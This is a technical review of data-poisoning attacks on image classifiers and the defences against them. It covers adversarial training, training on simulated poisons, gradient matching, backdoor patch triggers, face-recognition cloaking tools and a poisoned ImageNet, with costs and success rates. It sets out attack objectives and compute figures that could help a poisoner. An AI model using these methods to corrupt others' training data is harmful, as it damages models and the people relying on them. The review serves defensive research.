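3. Run a poisoning attack for five steps. The attack changes the 96 pictures, within the budget, so that training on them would push the model towards the false label on the targets.
4. Throw away the false label and restore the true ones.
5. Update the weights on all 128 pictures.

Suppose trucks are the most common pictures among the 96 and one of the 32 targets is a frog. The attack changes the truck pictures so that learning from them would make the model more likely to classify the frog as a truck. But in the same update, the model is also trained on the frog with the label "frog". It has to learn weights that fit the altered truck pictures while still classifying the frog correctly.

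The defender uses the most common label in the batch as the false label because gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, alters only pictures that already carry the label the poisoner wants the target to receive. If the defender chose the false label at random, few pictures in the batch might carry it, and the simulated attack would be a poor copy of the real one.

The simulated poisons are weaker than a real attacker's but very numerous. An attacker can use far more than five steps to craft a poison, and that poison has to keep working through a whole training run, while the defender's has to work only for the current weights. The defender poisons about three quarters of every batch, whereas the gradient-matching attacker in these tests poisoned 1% of the training set.

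### Why the defender can reuse any attack

In the notation of Geiping and colleagues, the defender solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_\theta(x_p+\Delta_p,\,y_p)+L_\theta(x_t+\Delta_t,\,y_t)\big] \quad \text{where } \Delta_p,\Delta_t \text{ minimise } L_{\text{adv}}(x_p+\Delta_p,\;x_t+\Delta_t,\;\theta)$$

Here $x_p$ is a picture to be poisoned, $x_t$ is a surrogate target, and $y_p$ and $y_t$ are their true labels. $\Delta_p$ and $\Delta_t$ are the changes to $x_p$ and $x_t$. For a targeted poison, $\Delta_t$ is zero because the attacker does not change the target, and for a backdoor, $\Delta_t$ is the trigger. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's objective, and the defender can use the objective of almost any published attack.

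This works because gradient matching and similar attacks need only one network, not a simulation of the victim's training. The defender can therefore calculate the attacker's objective at any point in training, using the network being trained.

For gradient matching the objective is

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x_t,\,y^{\text{adv}}),\;\nabla_\theta L(x_p+\Delta_p,\,y_p)\big)$$

where $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the false label. It is zero when the poison and the falsely labelled target would move the weights in exactly the same direction.

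A model with only two weights shows the effect. Suppose the gradient for the frog labelled "truck" is (3, 4) and the gradient for an unaltered truck picture is (4, −3). These are at right angles, so a small training step on the truck leaves the model's prediction for the frog almost unchanged. If the attacker alters the truck picture until its gradient is (3.5, 1), the cosine between the two gradients rises from 0 to about 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the altered truck then lowers the loss for calling the frog a truck by about 0.01 × (3 × 3.5 + 4 × 1), or 0.145. In the defender's version of the step, the update also includes the gradient for the correctly labelled frog, which counteracts that change.

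Other attacks fit the same formula. Poison Frogs makes a poison's internal features resemble the target's, so its objective is the distance between the two sets of features. Standard adversarial training is the special case in which $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the negative of the model's ordinary loss on the altered pictures.

The defender can copy any attack that somebody has described but has to choose which one, so the defense's generality is limited. Tao and colleagues' theorem for availability poisons does not depend on choosing an attack to copy.

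### Results against targeted poisons

Geiping and colleagues averaged success rates over 20 trials. For each trial, they picked a new target at random, made a new poison and trained a new model. The table shows results from the workshop version.

| Attack | What the victim trains | No defence | Simulated poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, from a pretrained start | 75% | 0% |
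| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% |
| Convex Polytope | Last layer only | 90% | 40% |

The two "polytope" attacks surround the target with poisons in the network's feature space, so that a classifier that learns the poisons' label tends to give the target the same label. In the 2022 revision, Geiping and colleagues also report a fall from 69.5% to 10% for MetaPoison, which simulates part of the victim's training.

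With effects this large, 20 trials are enough to show that the defence has an effect, but too few to show that it makes an attack impossible. If the true success rate of gradient matching against the defended model were 14%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 20 trials. The 15% for Poison Frogs is three successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. The weakest result, for Convex Polytope, seems to rest on only about ten trials, judging by its larger standard errors. A developer worried about a single damaging misclassification would want much tighter limits, and each further trial requires another training run.

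The attackers in these tests knew about the defence. This matters because a poisoner who prepares for ordinary training will often fail against any unusual training procedure. Geiping and colleagues point out that even a different learning rate or new data augmentation could make the attack fail. They found that the best adaptive attack was to train a copy of the victim's model with the same defence and settings, then make the poisons on that copy. When the victim retrained from a pretrained network, the researchers gave the attacker that defended network itself.

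They also let the attacker run the defender's algorithm while optimising the poison. This made the attack weaker, because the added changes hid the gradients that the attacker needed to follow. The result is somewhat reassuring, but when gradients are unhelpful, a failed attack may only mean that the attacker needs another way to search. The tests cover attackers who adapt existing methods to the defended model, so it is unknown how well a poison designed from the start for this defence would do.

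### Accuracy and time

The 2022 paper compares defences when the victim retrains only the last layer, using an attack that always succeeds against an undefended model. The three most useful rows are these:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 minutes |
| Simulated poisons | 10% | 88.64% | 40 minutes |
| Ordinary adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 minutes |

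Ordinary adversarial training stopped the poison at least as well as training on simulated poisons, though the difference between attack success rates of 5% and 10% is only one success in 20 trials. Training on simulated poisons reduced accuracy less, by 3.3 points compared with 14.2 for ordinary adversarial training. The undefended model misclassified about 8 clean pictures in 100, the model trained on simulated poisons about 11, and the adversarially trained model about 22.

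Ordinary adversarial training works here even though the target is not a slightly altered training picture, probably because the attacker needs small changes to have a large effect on the network's features. Adversarial training makes the features less sensitive to small changes, so the attacker can no longer give a truck picture the features of a frog within the allowed amount of change. It also makes the network ignore useful patterns everywhere, which lowers accuracy. Training against simulated poisons keeps more of the accuracy, probably because the network learns to resist only the kind of change that would mislabel another picture.

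Two filters, which remove suspicious examples, did as well as any defence in the same comparison. But Geiping and colleagues had given the filters the exact number of poisons in the training set. A real developer wouldn't know this number, and would leave some poisons in by guessing too low or throw away good data by guessing too high.

Filters did much worse when the victim trained the whole network from scratch. In that test, the attacker used gradient matching and poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. Geiping and colleagues again gave the filters the number of poisons to look for, but training against simulated poisons still protected the model far better. Filters may work better in last-layer retraining because the features are fixed, so a truck picture with a frog's features stands out among the other trucks. When a network is still learning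 its features, the poison may not stand out in this way.

The from-scratch comparison also included differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the weights and masks it with noise. Like ordinary adversarial training, it lost more accuracy for the protection it gave than training against simulated poisons did. With simulated poisons, the defender can adjust the trade-off between accuracy and protection by changing the share of each batch assigned to the poisoned group. Geiping and colleagues tried shares from 25% to 87.5%.

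Other researchers have mainly objected to the amount of computation that simulated poisons require. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) proposes dropping isolated examples during training. It reports that this method ran 6.9 times faster than training against simulated poisons, with similarly high accuracy and low attack success, and it calls simulated poisons prohibitive for larger datasets. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), by the same three researchers, presents another defence that needs little computation and places simulated poisons among methods that need too much for even medium-sized datasets.

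They had rival methods to promote, but Geiping and colleagues' own table also shows a fivefold increase in training time, from 8 minutes to 40. Ordinary adversarial training slows training by about as much. If computing time were the only obstacle, a developer who can run ordinary adversarial training on a large dataset could therefore probably train against simulated poisons too.

### Patch triggers

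Simulating a backdoor with a visible patch as its trigger is simpler, because the defender draws a random patch instead of searching for a worst-case change. The defender adds the patch to pictures in both groups and trains on them with their true labels. The patch then appears on frogs and trucks alike, so it doesn't predict either label, which discourages the network from relying on patches in general. For backdoors, the defender put half of each batch in the poisoned group instead of three quarters.

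In the workshop version, this cut the success rate of patch triggers from 87.38% to 12.93% for a network trained from scratch. A hidden-trigger attack was harder to stop. In this attack, the attacker optimises small changes to the training pictures and reveals the patch only when the model is in use. With last-layer retraining, the defence cut the attack's success rate by a little over half, from 55.59% to 24.78%.

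Geiping and colleagues also report a poor result for optimised patches in their 2022 revision, so the 12.93% is evidence only about randomly drawn patches. In the workshop version, they had already named backdoors as the case where they most wanted to understand the defence better. A random patch is a guess at the attacker's trigger, and the method gives no assurance about triggers unlike the guesses.

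### What a batch needs with 1,000 classes

Nearly all of these experiments use CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, but the attack has been tested at a larger scale. Fowl (2022), in *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, describes gradient matching as the first targeted poison to work on modern networks trained at an industrial scale, after earlier attacks that worked only in toy settings. Fowl helped to develop both the attack and the defence.

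Using the defence on ImageNet would affect the step that picks the false label, as well as computing time. That step depends on how many pictures in a batch share a label, and this number falls as the number of classes grows. The following figures are inferred from the algorithm, not taken from a published result. They assume equally common classes and randomly drawn batches.

| Classes | Batch size | Pictures to poison | Pictures with the commonest label |
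|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 | 96 | about 14 |
| 1,000 | 256 | 192 | 2 or 3 |
| 1,000 | about 7,000 | about 5,200 | about 14 |

With ten classes, each label appears 9.6 times on average among the 96 pictures, and the most common one appears about 14 times by chance. With 1,000 classes and a batch twice as large, most labels don't appear at all. The simulated attacker would have two or three suitable pictures to change the labels of 64 targets, while a real attacker on ImageNet has several hundred pictures for one target, so the model would mostly learn to resist an attack too weak to matter.

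Counting poisons may understate the problem, because most of them contribute nothing. Yang and colleagues took 500 gradient-matching poisons for CIFAR-10 and looked for the smallest subset that could make the attack succeed on its own. When the victim model trained from scratch, that subset contained only 8% of the poisons. Their explanation is that most pictures' gradients can't be brought close enough to the target's within the perturbation budget. If 8% also held for simulated poisons, a group of 14 would contain about one effective poison on average, and a group of two or three would contain none about four times out of five.

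The defence is still possible on ImageNet. A developer with many processors could use batches of several thousand pictures. With fewer processors, the developer could choose the false label first and then fill part of the batch with pictures of that class, or draw each batch from only a few classes. But these batches would not be random samples of the data, which could affect accuracy, and the developer would have to test whether the defence still worked. A poor result from the unmodified algorithm on 1,000 classes would be hard to interpret, because the cause could be the small number of matching labels in each batch rather than a weakness in training on simulated poisons.

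### Training on the output of a public tool

The defender can avoid the batch problem by making the simulated poisons before training starts. This is easiest when the poisoner uses a tool that anyone can download. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested this approach on two such tools, Fawkes and LowKey, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*.

Both tools are for people who don't want face-recognition companies to identify them. A user runs each photograph through the tool before posting it, and the tool makes changes that are hard to see. A company that collects the altered photographs should then fail to recognise the same person in an unaltered one, such as a picture from a security camera. In the language of poisoning, the user is the attacker and the company is the defender. Fawkes had over 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

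The recognition system in the main tests uses a pretrained network, called a feature extractor, to turn each face into a list of numbers. Given a new photograph $x$, it finds the stored photograph $x'$ with the smallest distance

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2$$

where $g$ is the feature extractor, and returns the name attached to $x'$. The tools move a user's stored photographs far from where the user's real face would be, so that the nearest match is usually somebody else.

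Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used FaceScrub, a dataset of over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each experiment they treated one celebrity as the user and altered all of that person's training pictures, but none of the other 529 celebrities' pictures. They repeated this with 20 different celebrities. With a standard extractor called WebFace, the system misidentified the protected user in 55% to 77% of unaltered test pictures, depending on the tool and its version. The error rate for unprotected users was 8%.

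To build the defence, the researchers ran pictures of 265 of the celebrities through the tools, without needing to know how the tools worked. They then fine-tuned the extractor on the original and altered pictures together, each with the right name, so that it learned to give both versions of a face similar features. This took only 500 training steps with 32 pictures each. Afterwards, the error rate for the 20 users who had altered their pictures was no higher than for the average user, even though none of the 20 were among the 265 celebrities.

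Without any further training, the same extractor also resisted the tools on PubFig, a second dataset of over 11,000 pictures of 150 celebrities. The defence also worked when the company trained a classifier on top of the extractor, whether it adjusted only the last layer or the whole network. Before the defence, last-layer training had been the easiest to poison, with error rates of at least 93%.

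These results are strong, but ordinary adversarial training may explain part of them. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers fine-tuned an extractor that the makers of Fawkes had already trained adversarially on other faces, while the undefended baseline was a standard extractor. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the 500 fine-tuning steps on the tools' output from the effect of the earlier training.

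Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explain that the defender's task was also easier than in adversarial training, because the user's changes are fixed and don't respond to the model as it learns. This may be why the protection reduced accuracy little or not at all. The researchers also combined a robust extractor with MagFace, a more accurate one, and used the robust one only when MagFace's match had low confidence. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and still resisted the poisons.

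A company could also look for altered pictures and discard them. A detector trained on 25 people's pictures recognised altered pictures of 20 other people with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall, so it raised almost no false alarms and missed almost no altered pictures. Detectors were less predictable on pictures altered by a tool they hadn't been trained on. One trained on Fawkes pictures was right 99.4% of the time when tested on LowKey pictures, but one trained on LowKey pictures was right only 71.9% of the time when tested on Fawkes pictures, because it missed more than half of them. Training on simulated poisons also depends on having the right poisons to simulate.

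### Who moves last

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude more generally that the order of events favors the company. A user can't change a photograph once the company has collected it, but the company can choose its training method afterwards and switch to another later. The user's changes therefore have to fool every future model, because the company needs only one that resists them. Since a face changes slowly, the company can then keep using the old photographs and ignore any new ones that carry a better poison.

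An evasion attack reverses the order, which makes defense harder because the attacker can study the finished model before choosing what to do.

The paper's evidence for the advantage of waiting comes from face models that appeared within a year of the tools. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, released in April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on the extractor it was designed to fool, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey still worked against MagFace. The researchers then adapted CLIP, OpenAI's general network trained on pictures and captions, to recognise faces, and LowKey caused an error rate of only 16% on it. Nobody had trained either model to resist these tools.

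Updating the tool didn't help users who had already posted pictures. The extractor that version 1.0 of Fawkes could fool completely had an error rate of 6% when half of a user's photographs were altered by the first version and half by version 1.0. A single unaltered photograph online also greatly weakened the protection.

The experiments used tidy datasets of celebrities with only one poisoning user at a time, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the company's job easier. They also describe a possible way to counter training on a tool's output. If the tool altered each user's pictures according to a secret random key, a model trained to resist one user's changes might not resist another's. They knew of no tool that did this, and such a tool would not stop a company that waited for a better model.

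The argument applies less to a hostile poisoner when the developer knows less about the attack. A targeted poison in a web collection is also fixed once the developer has downloaded it, so the developer still chooses the training method last. But the attacker has no reason to publish the poisoning method as a tool, and may need the attack to work only once, on the next model the developer releases. The face-recognition company can test its system on known faces and see whether it fails, but a developer who doesn't know the target can't run such a test and may never learn that there was a reason to wait or retrain.

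## A poisoned ImageNet, and how large the tests of the defence have been

Testing a defence on a large dataset requires an attack shown to work there. For availability poisons, such an attack has existed since 2021, when *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* presented ImageNet-P, a poisoned version of the whole of ImageNet. The researchers released the code to encourage work on defences, but ran adversarial training only on CIFAR-10.

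### Poisoning a million photographs

The group avoided the poisoner's two-level problem by leaving the victim's training out of the calculation. They took one network already trained on clean pictures, kept its weights $\theta^*$ fixed, and searched for the change to each picture that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\, g(y_i)\big)$$

Here $g(y_i)$ is a wrong label chosen by a fixed rule, as in the similar poison that Tao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. This rule moves every label three places along the list of classes. A simpler, untargeted version has no $g$ and only raises the loss on the true label, so a picture may move towards any wrong class.

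This is an ordinary evasion attack, PGD with 250 steps, applied to training pictures. It suits large datasets because each picture's change depends only on that picture and the fixed network. The group processed ImageNet in batches of 25,000 to save memory, which did not affect the result. A social media company could likewise alter each photograph as it arrives. The method in *Unlearnable Examples* alternates between updating a network and updating the noise, so it needs the whole training set at once.

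The number of steps gives a rough estimate of the compute needed. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so poisoning takes 250 forward-backward passes per picture if the search starts only once. The victim models in the main ImageNet experiment trained for 100 epochs, or 100 passes per picture, so poisoning ImageNet takes about as much compute as two or three ordinary training runs. Adversarial training with a seven-step search would take about 800 passes per picture over the same 100 epochs, so the defender would need more compute than the poisoner.

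A poisoner can use less compute by running a shorter search. With 50 steps instead of 250, the untargeted poison still cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.53%, compared with 6.25% for the full search. The poisoner mainly needs a network trained on clean data. The group downloaded a public one for ImageNet, but the owner of a private collection would have to train one first.

### What the poison did to ImageNet

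The group trained new ResNet-18 networks from scratch on the poisoned photographs. On clean ImageNet the same network reached 66.56%.

| Poison | Attack budget 4/255 | Attack budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 45.07% | 36.63% |
| Each class pushed towards another | 3.57% | 1.45% |

With a budget of 8/255 and 40 epochs of training, the stronger poison lowered ImageNet accuracy from 65.70% to 1.57%. In the same setting, the group's previous poison lowered it to 37.58%. That poison, from *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), adapted gradient matching to lower accuracy on all clean pictures.

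The two versions of the newer poison were about equally strong on CIFAR-10, where they left a ResNet-18 with 6.25% and 7.25% accuracy, but they differed by 35 points on ImageNet. According to the paper, untargeted changes push most photographs towards a few classes, so the added features reveal little about the label and the network ignores them. With a fixed rule, each class receives features that identify it. CIFAR-10's ten classes were too few to reveal this difference, so results for a defence on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to ImageNet either.

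On CIFAR-10, a poisoned ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of its altered training pictures but only 6.16% of their clean originals. The clean pictures act like evasion attacks on this network, which also fits the geometric argument for adversarial training.

### With some clean photographs in the mix

A developer may have some photographs that the poisoner never touched. The group tested this case on ImageNet by training models on a clean part of the dataset alone, then on the same part together with the poisoned remainder. The poison had a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the models trained for 40 epochs.

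| Clean share of ImageNet | Clean part alone | Clean part plus poisoned rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

The poisoned photographs are nearly worthless for training, but they also do little harm. Adding more than a million of them to the clean 10% of the dataset raised accuracy by 2.6 points, and adding the poisoned half to a clean half lowered it by 1.6 points. Later work on other poisons agrees. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) argues that such poisons cannot lower accuracy much when they cover only part of a dataset. *UnSeg* (2024), which poisons pictures used to train models that outline objects, found that models trained on a mixed dataset performed the same as models trained on its clean part alone.

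This attack is therefore a poor one for an outsider, who would lower the model's accuracy only from 65.70% to 63.95% even by poisoning a fifth of ImageNet. It does more damage when the poison covers every example of a class. In a face-recognition test, the group altered all the training pictures of 50 people and none of 10,525 others. Accuracy on the 50 fell from 86% to 8%.

### The experiment that is missing

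On CIFAR-10, adversarial training was the only defence in the paper that worked. It gave 83.01% accuracy on the class-targeted poison, averaged over five runs, compared with 94.56% for ordinary training on clean data. The next best defence, differentially private training, gave 24.61%.

The paper reports no such result for ImageNet, in the main text or the appendix. It cites a public code library's figures for adversarial training on *clean* ImageNet, which lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%, and predicts that accuracy would fall further on poisoned data. The paper doesn't give the defence budget used to get 47.91%. The budget matters because the poison is almost as damaging at 4/255 as at 8/255, and a developer facing the 4/255 poison could use a smaller defence budget and would probably lose less accuracy.

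The prediction is plausible, but the defence could still work. On CIFAR-10, this poison only slightly reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained models. In their 2022 paper, Tao and colleagues measured 77.35% after adversarial training on the poisoned data and 82.17% after adversarial training on clean data. Zhu and colleagues found a gap of only 2.4 points. If the gap on ImageNet were similar, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 would still classify more than 40% of photographs correctly, which is far better than 1.45%. But this is a guess, and the effect of the number of classes on the attack shows how such guesses can go wrong.

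Ordinary training with a tenth of ImageNet clean gave 45% to 48% accuracy, about the same as adversarial training on all of ImageNet with no poison. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, with 82.30% from training on a clean tenth alone and 83.01% from adversarial training on fully poisoned data. The ImageNet comparison is loose because the figures come from different networks, but it suggests that at these accuracies a developer would want adversarial training only when less than about a tenth of the photographs are clean.

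### A targeted attack on ImageNet

The same imbalance between attack and defence exists for targeted poisons. Gradient matching succeeds on ImageNet with a few hundred altered photographs and takes little computation. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need over 500 days on one of their graphics processors to poison ImageNet for a ResNet-18. Gradient matching needs less than four hours, because the attacker can download a trained network and has to process only the poisoned photographs.

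The success rates on ImageNet are less precise than those on CIFAR-10, because Geiping and colleagues trained only one model per target, instead of eight, for ten targets. At a poison rate of 0.05%, the attack succeeded in eight of the ten runs (80%). It clearly works at this size, but the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

They also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the model's design. They uploaded about 950,000 ImageNet photographs, 0.1% of them poisoned, and had the service train five models. The attack had a budget of 32/255 and a single target. The attacker's label was the top prediction in one model and among the top five in all five. These results are weaker than those on known networks, but the attacker knew neither the network nor the training method.

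The defence experiments in *Witches' Brew* used CIFAR-10. Differentially private training reduced the success rate of the paper's gradient-matching attack below 15% only when it also lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Much of the same group later trained models against simulated poisons, and again tested the defence against gradient matching on CIFAR-10.

Training time may explain some of this. For a network trained from scratch, Geiping and colleagues report that training against simulated gradient matching took 4 hours 14 minutes, compared with 16 minutes without a defence, or about 16 times as long. When they retrained only the last layer, the increase was fivefold. An ImageNet test with ten targets would need ten defended runs. If the 16-fold ratio stayed the same, these would take as long as 160 ordinary ImageNet runs, and a well-informed attacker would also have to train a defended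 copy of the model. Testing adversarial training against ImageNet-P is much easier, because one training run gives a success rate over the entire test set.

### How large the tests have been

At least fourteen papers from 2021 to 2026 report adversarial training on poisoned images, and ten of them used CIFAR-10. They include three not yet described that present new poisons: *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021), *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024), and *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The table sorts the tests by training data. SVHN is the set of house numbers that Tao and colleagues used.

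| Poisoned training data | Pictures | Classes | Picture size | Who ran adversarial training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes of ImageNet | 2,600 | 2 | 224 by 224 | Tao and colleagues, 2021 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 32 by 32 | Tao and colleagues, 2021 and 2022; *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*; Geiping and colleagues; *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*; Qin and colleagues; *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*; Liu and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
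| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 32 by 32 | Tao and colleagues, 2022; *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*; *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 10 | 32 by 32 | Tao and colleagues, 2021; *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* |
| Larger subsets of ImageNet | about 130,000 for 100 classes | usually 100 | usually 224 by 224 | *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* |
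| All of ImageNet | about 1.28 million | 1,000 | 224 by 224 | none found |

The victim model in these tests is nearly always a ResNet-18, and the usual attack budget is 8/255. Against an 8/255 attack, Zhu and colleagues tried defence budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, and Liu and colleagues tried 2/255 to 16/255. Geiping and colleagues used an attack budget of 16/255 and a defence budget of 8/255 or 16/255. The attack budget in the two-class test was about 25/255.

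The other papers don't change these findings much. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks, with a defence budget of 4/255 for all but one poison. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) compares its defence with others, including adversarial training at 8/255, and its datasets include the first 100 classes of ImageNet. *UnSeg* tried a version of adversarial training made for outlining objects. The model's outlines still overlapped with the true ones by only 28.5% on average, and JPEG compression worked better.

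The fourth, *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training on its poison. It calls the model largely unusable because this is 21.5 points below the accuracy from training on the original data. But adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data too, so the defence itself probably caused some of the drop.

A search of research preprints from 2021 to 2026 found no test of adversarial training on the whole of a poisoned ImageNet, or on any larger set of poisoned images, though a company could have run one without publishing it. The most recent paper that might include such a test is by Wang and colleagues, which names ImageNet as one of its two main benchmarks and compares poisons under seven defences. However, the accuracy range it highlights is for CIFAR-10, and "ImageNet" in this literature often means a subset.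 For example, *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* labels its results "ImageNet" in a table whose caption says "ImageNet subset".

The largest subsets in these papers have about a tenth of ImageNet's photographs and classes. They show that researchers can run adversarial training on full-sized photographs with many more than two classes. It is unclear whether the defence would still leave a useful model with 1,000 classes, because its accuracy on clean ImageNet is already low.

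The researchers' aims may explain the gap better than any known failure. Only two of the fourteen papers, by Tao and colleagues and by Geiping and colleagues in 2021, propose adversarial training or a variant of it as a defence. Nine present poisons, two present rival defences and one is a benchmark. For most of these researchers, adversarial training is one comparison among many, and the slowest to run. They have little reason to spend much computing time on it when reviewers accept CIFAR-10. Researchers in the wider field have the same habit. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed methods that protect pictures by altering them and concluded that "evidence beyond controlled benchmarks remains scarce".

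Poisons designed to survive adversarial training also take a long time to make. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced one, which Tao and colleagues needed 1,350 minutes to make for CIFAR-10, compared with 36 minutes for their own poison. If the time grew only with the number of pictures, the slower poison would take more than three weeks for ImageNet on the same hardware, and ImageNet's larger pictures would add to that. ImageNet-P takes little computation to make, partly because its makers did not design it to withstand adversarial training. A good result against it would therefore not show how well the defence works at that scale against a poison designed to survive it.

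## The cost of adversarial training on large image datasets, and its cheaper rivals

The ImageNet-P paper predicted in 2021 that adversarial training would lose too much accuracy on ImageNet, citing a ResNet-50 that had lost 28 points. Researchers have since run adversarial training on much larger networks and on more than a billion photographs. They did not poison the photographs for these experiments, but the results show how much compute the defence needs and how much accuracy it loses at that scale.

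### Counting the passes

Most of the work in training a network goes into gradients. For each picture, the computer runs the network forward to get an answer, then backward to find how the loss depends on the weights. Adversarial training with $K$ attack steps needs $K$ such passes to find the worst change, because every step requires a new gradient with respect to the picture, and one more pass to update the weights. If one pass costs $P$, the cost relative to ordinary training is

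$$\frac{KP + P}{P} = K + 1$$

Adversarial training with seven attack steps, as Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, takes about eight times as much compute as ordinary training, and with three steps it takes four times as much. The formula assumes that both methods process the same number of images and that the two kinds of gradient take about the same compute. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that fit the formula. Compared with one attack step, two steps took 1.5 times as much compute for a training stage and three took twice as much, matching the predicted ratios of 3/2 and 4/2.

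One of the larger ImageNet runs they list is a ConvNeXt-L, a network with 198 million weights. It processed 384 million pictures, or all of ImageNet 300 times, with three attack steps. That makes about 1.54 billion passes. The published total is $5.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 34.5 billion per pass, and ordinary training on the same number of pictures would take a quarter of that. (A ConvNeXt-L needs about 34 billion operations for the forward half of a pass alone, so the published totals probably leave out the backward half. This doesn't affect comparisons between runs.)

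The paper's own largest run took $6.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, twelve times as many. The network, ViT-g/14, has about a billion weights and processed over five billion pictures. The run would have taken far more computation if Wang and colleagues had not shrunk most of the pictures to 84 by 84 pixels and used two attack steps on them instead of three. A 336-pixel picture, the largest size they used, has 16 times as many pixels as an 84-pixel one, and three attack steps take four passes, while two take three. Each shrunken picture would therefore have needed about 16 × 4/3, or 21, times as much computation at full size with three steps. They estimate about 20 times, which they call computationally infeasible.

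### Large runs on clean photographs

Wang and colleagues' method, AdvXL, uses a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Smaller images produce shorter sequences, which take less computation. Training begins with a long stage on small images with a weak attack, followed by a short stage on full-sized images with a three-step attack.

The test of this design used a small ViT and ImageNet alone. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels in the first stage cut compute by three quarters, but lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0% and robust accuracy (accuracy on test images that an attacker has altered) from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

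For the billion-weight network, they added DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion web pictures with captions instead of class labels. A pretrained, fixed text network turns each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to give each picture numbers close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions, while the attack changes the picture to spoil the match.

Changes to the network's design improved robustness with less compute. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that even small changes had a large effect. The most important was replacing the layer that cuts the image into patches with several convolutional layers. The table compares their best-known design with AdvXL and a 2023 Swin-L, which held the previous record. The models are attacked with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, using a budget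 of 4/255.

| Network | Weights | Training pictures | Operations | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional first layers (Singh and colleagues) | 198 million | ImageNet | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, plus pretraining | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | ImageNet | $5.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ViT-g/14 (Wang and colleagues) | 1,013 million | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | $6.3 \times 10^{20}$ | 83.9% | 71.0% |

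The best robust accuracy on ImageNet rose quickly between 2022 and 2024 but has barely risen since. In 2022 it was 38.14% on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models kept by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, according to *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022). AdvXL reached 71.0% two years later, and Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) have since reached 71.54% in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*.

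None of these figures comes with a result for the same network trained ordinarily, so the exact loss of accuracy is unknown. It cannot exceed the gap to a perfect score, which is 16.1 points for ViT-g/14 and 21.1 for Swin-L. Ordinary networks don't come close to a perfect score on ImageNet, so the true losses must be well below those limits, which are themselves below the 28 points that the ResNet-50 lost. The smaller losses may be partly due to the attack budget as well as to better training, since the ResNet-50 figure was reported without one.

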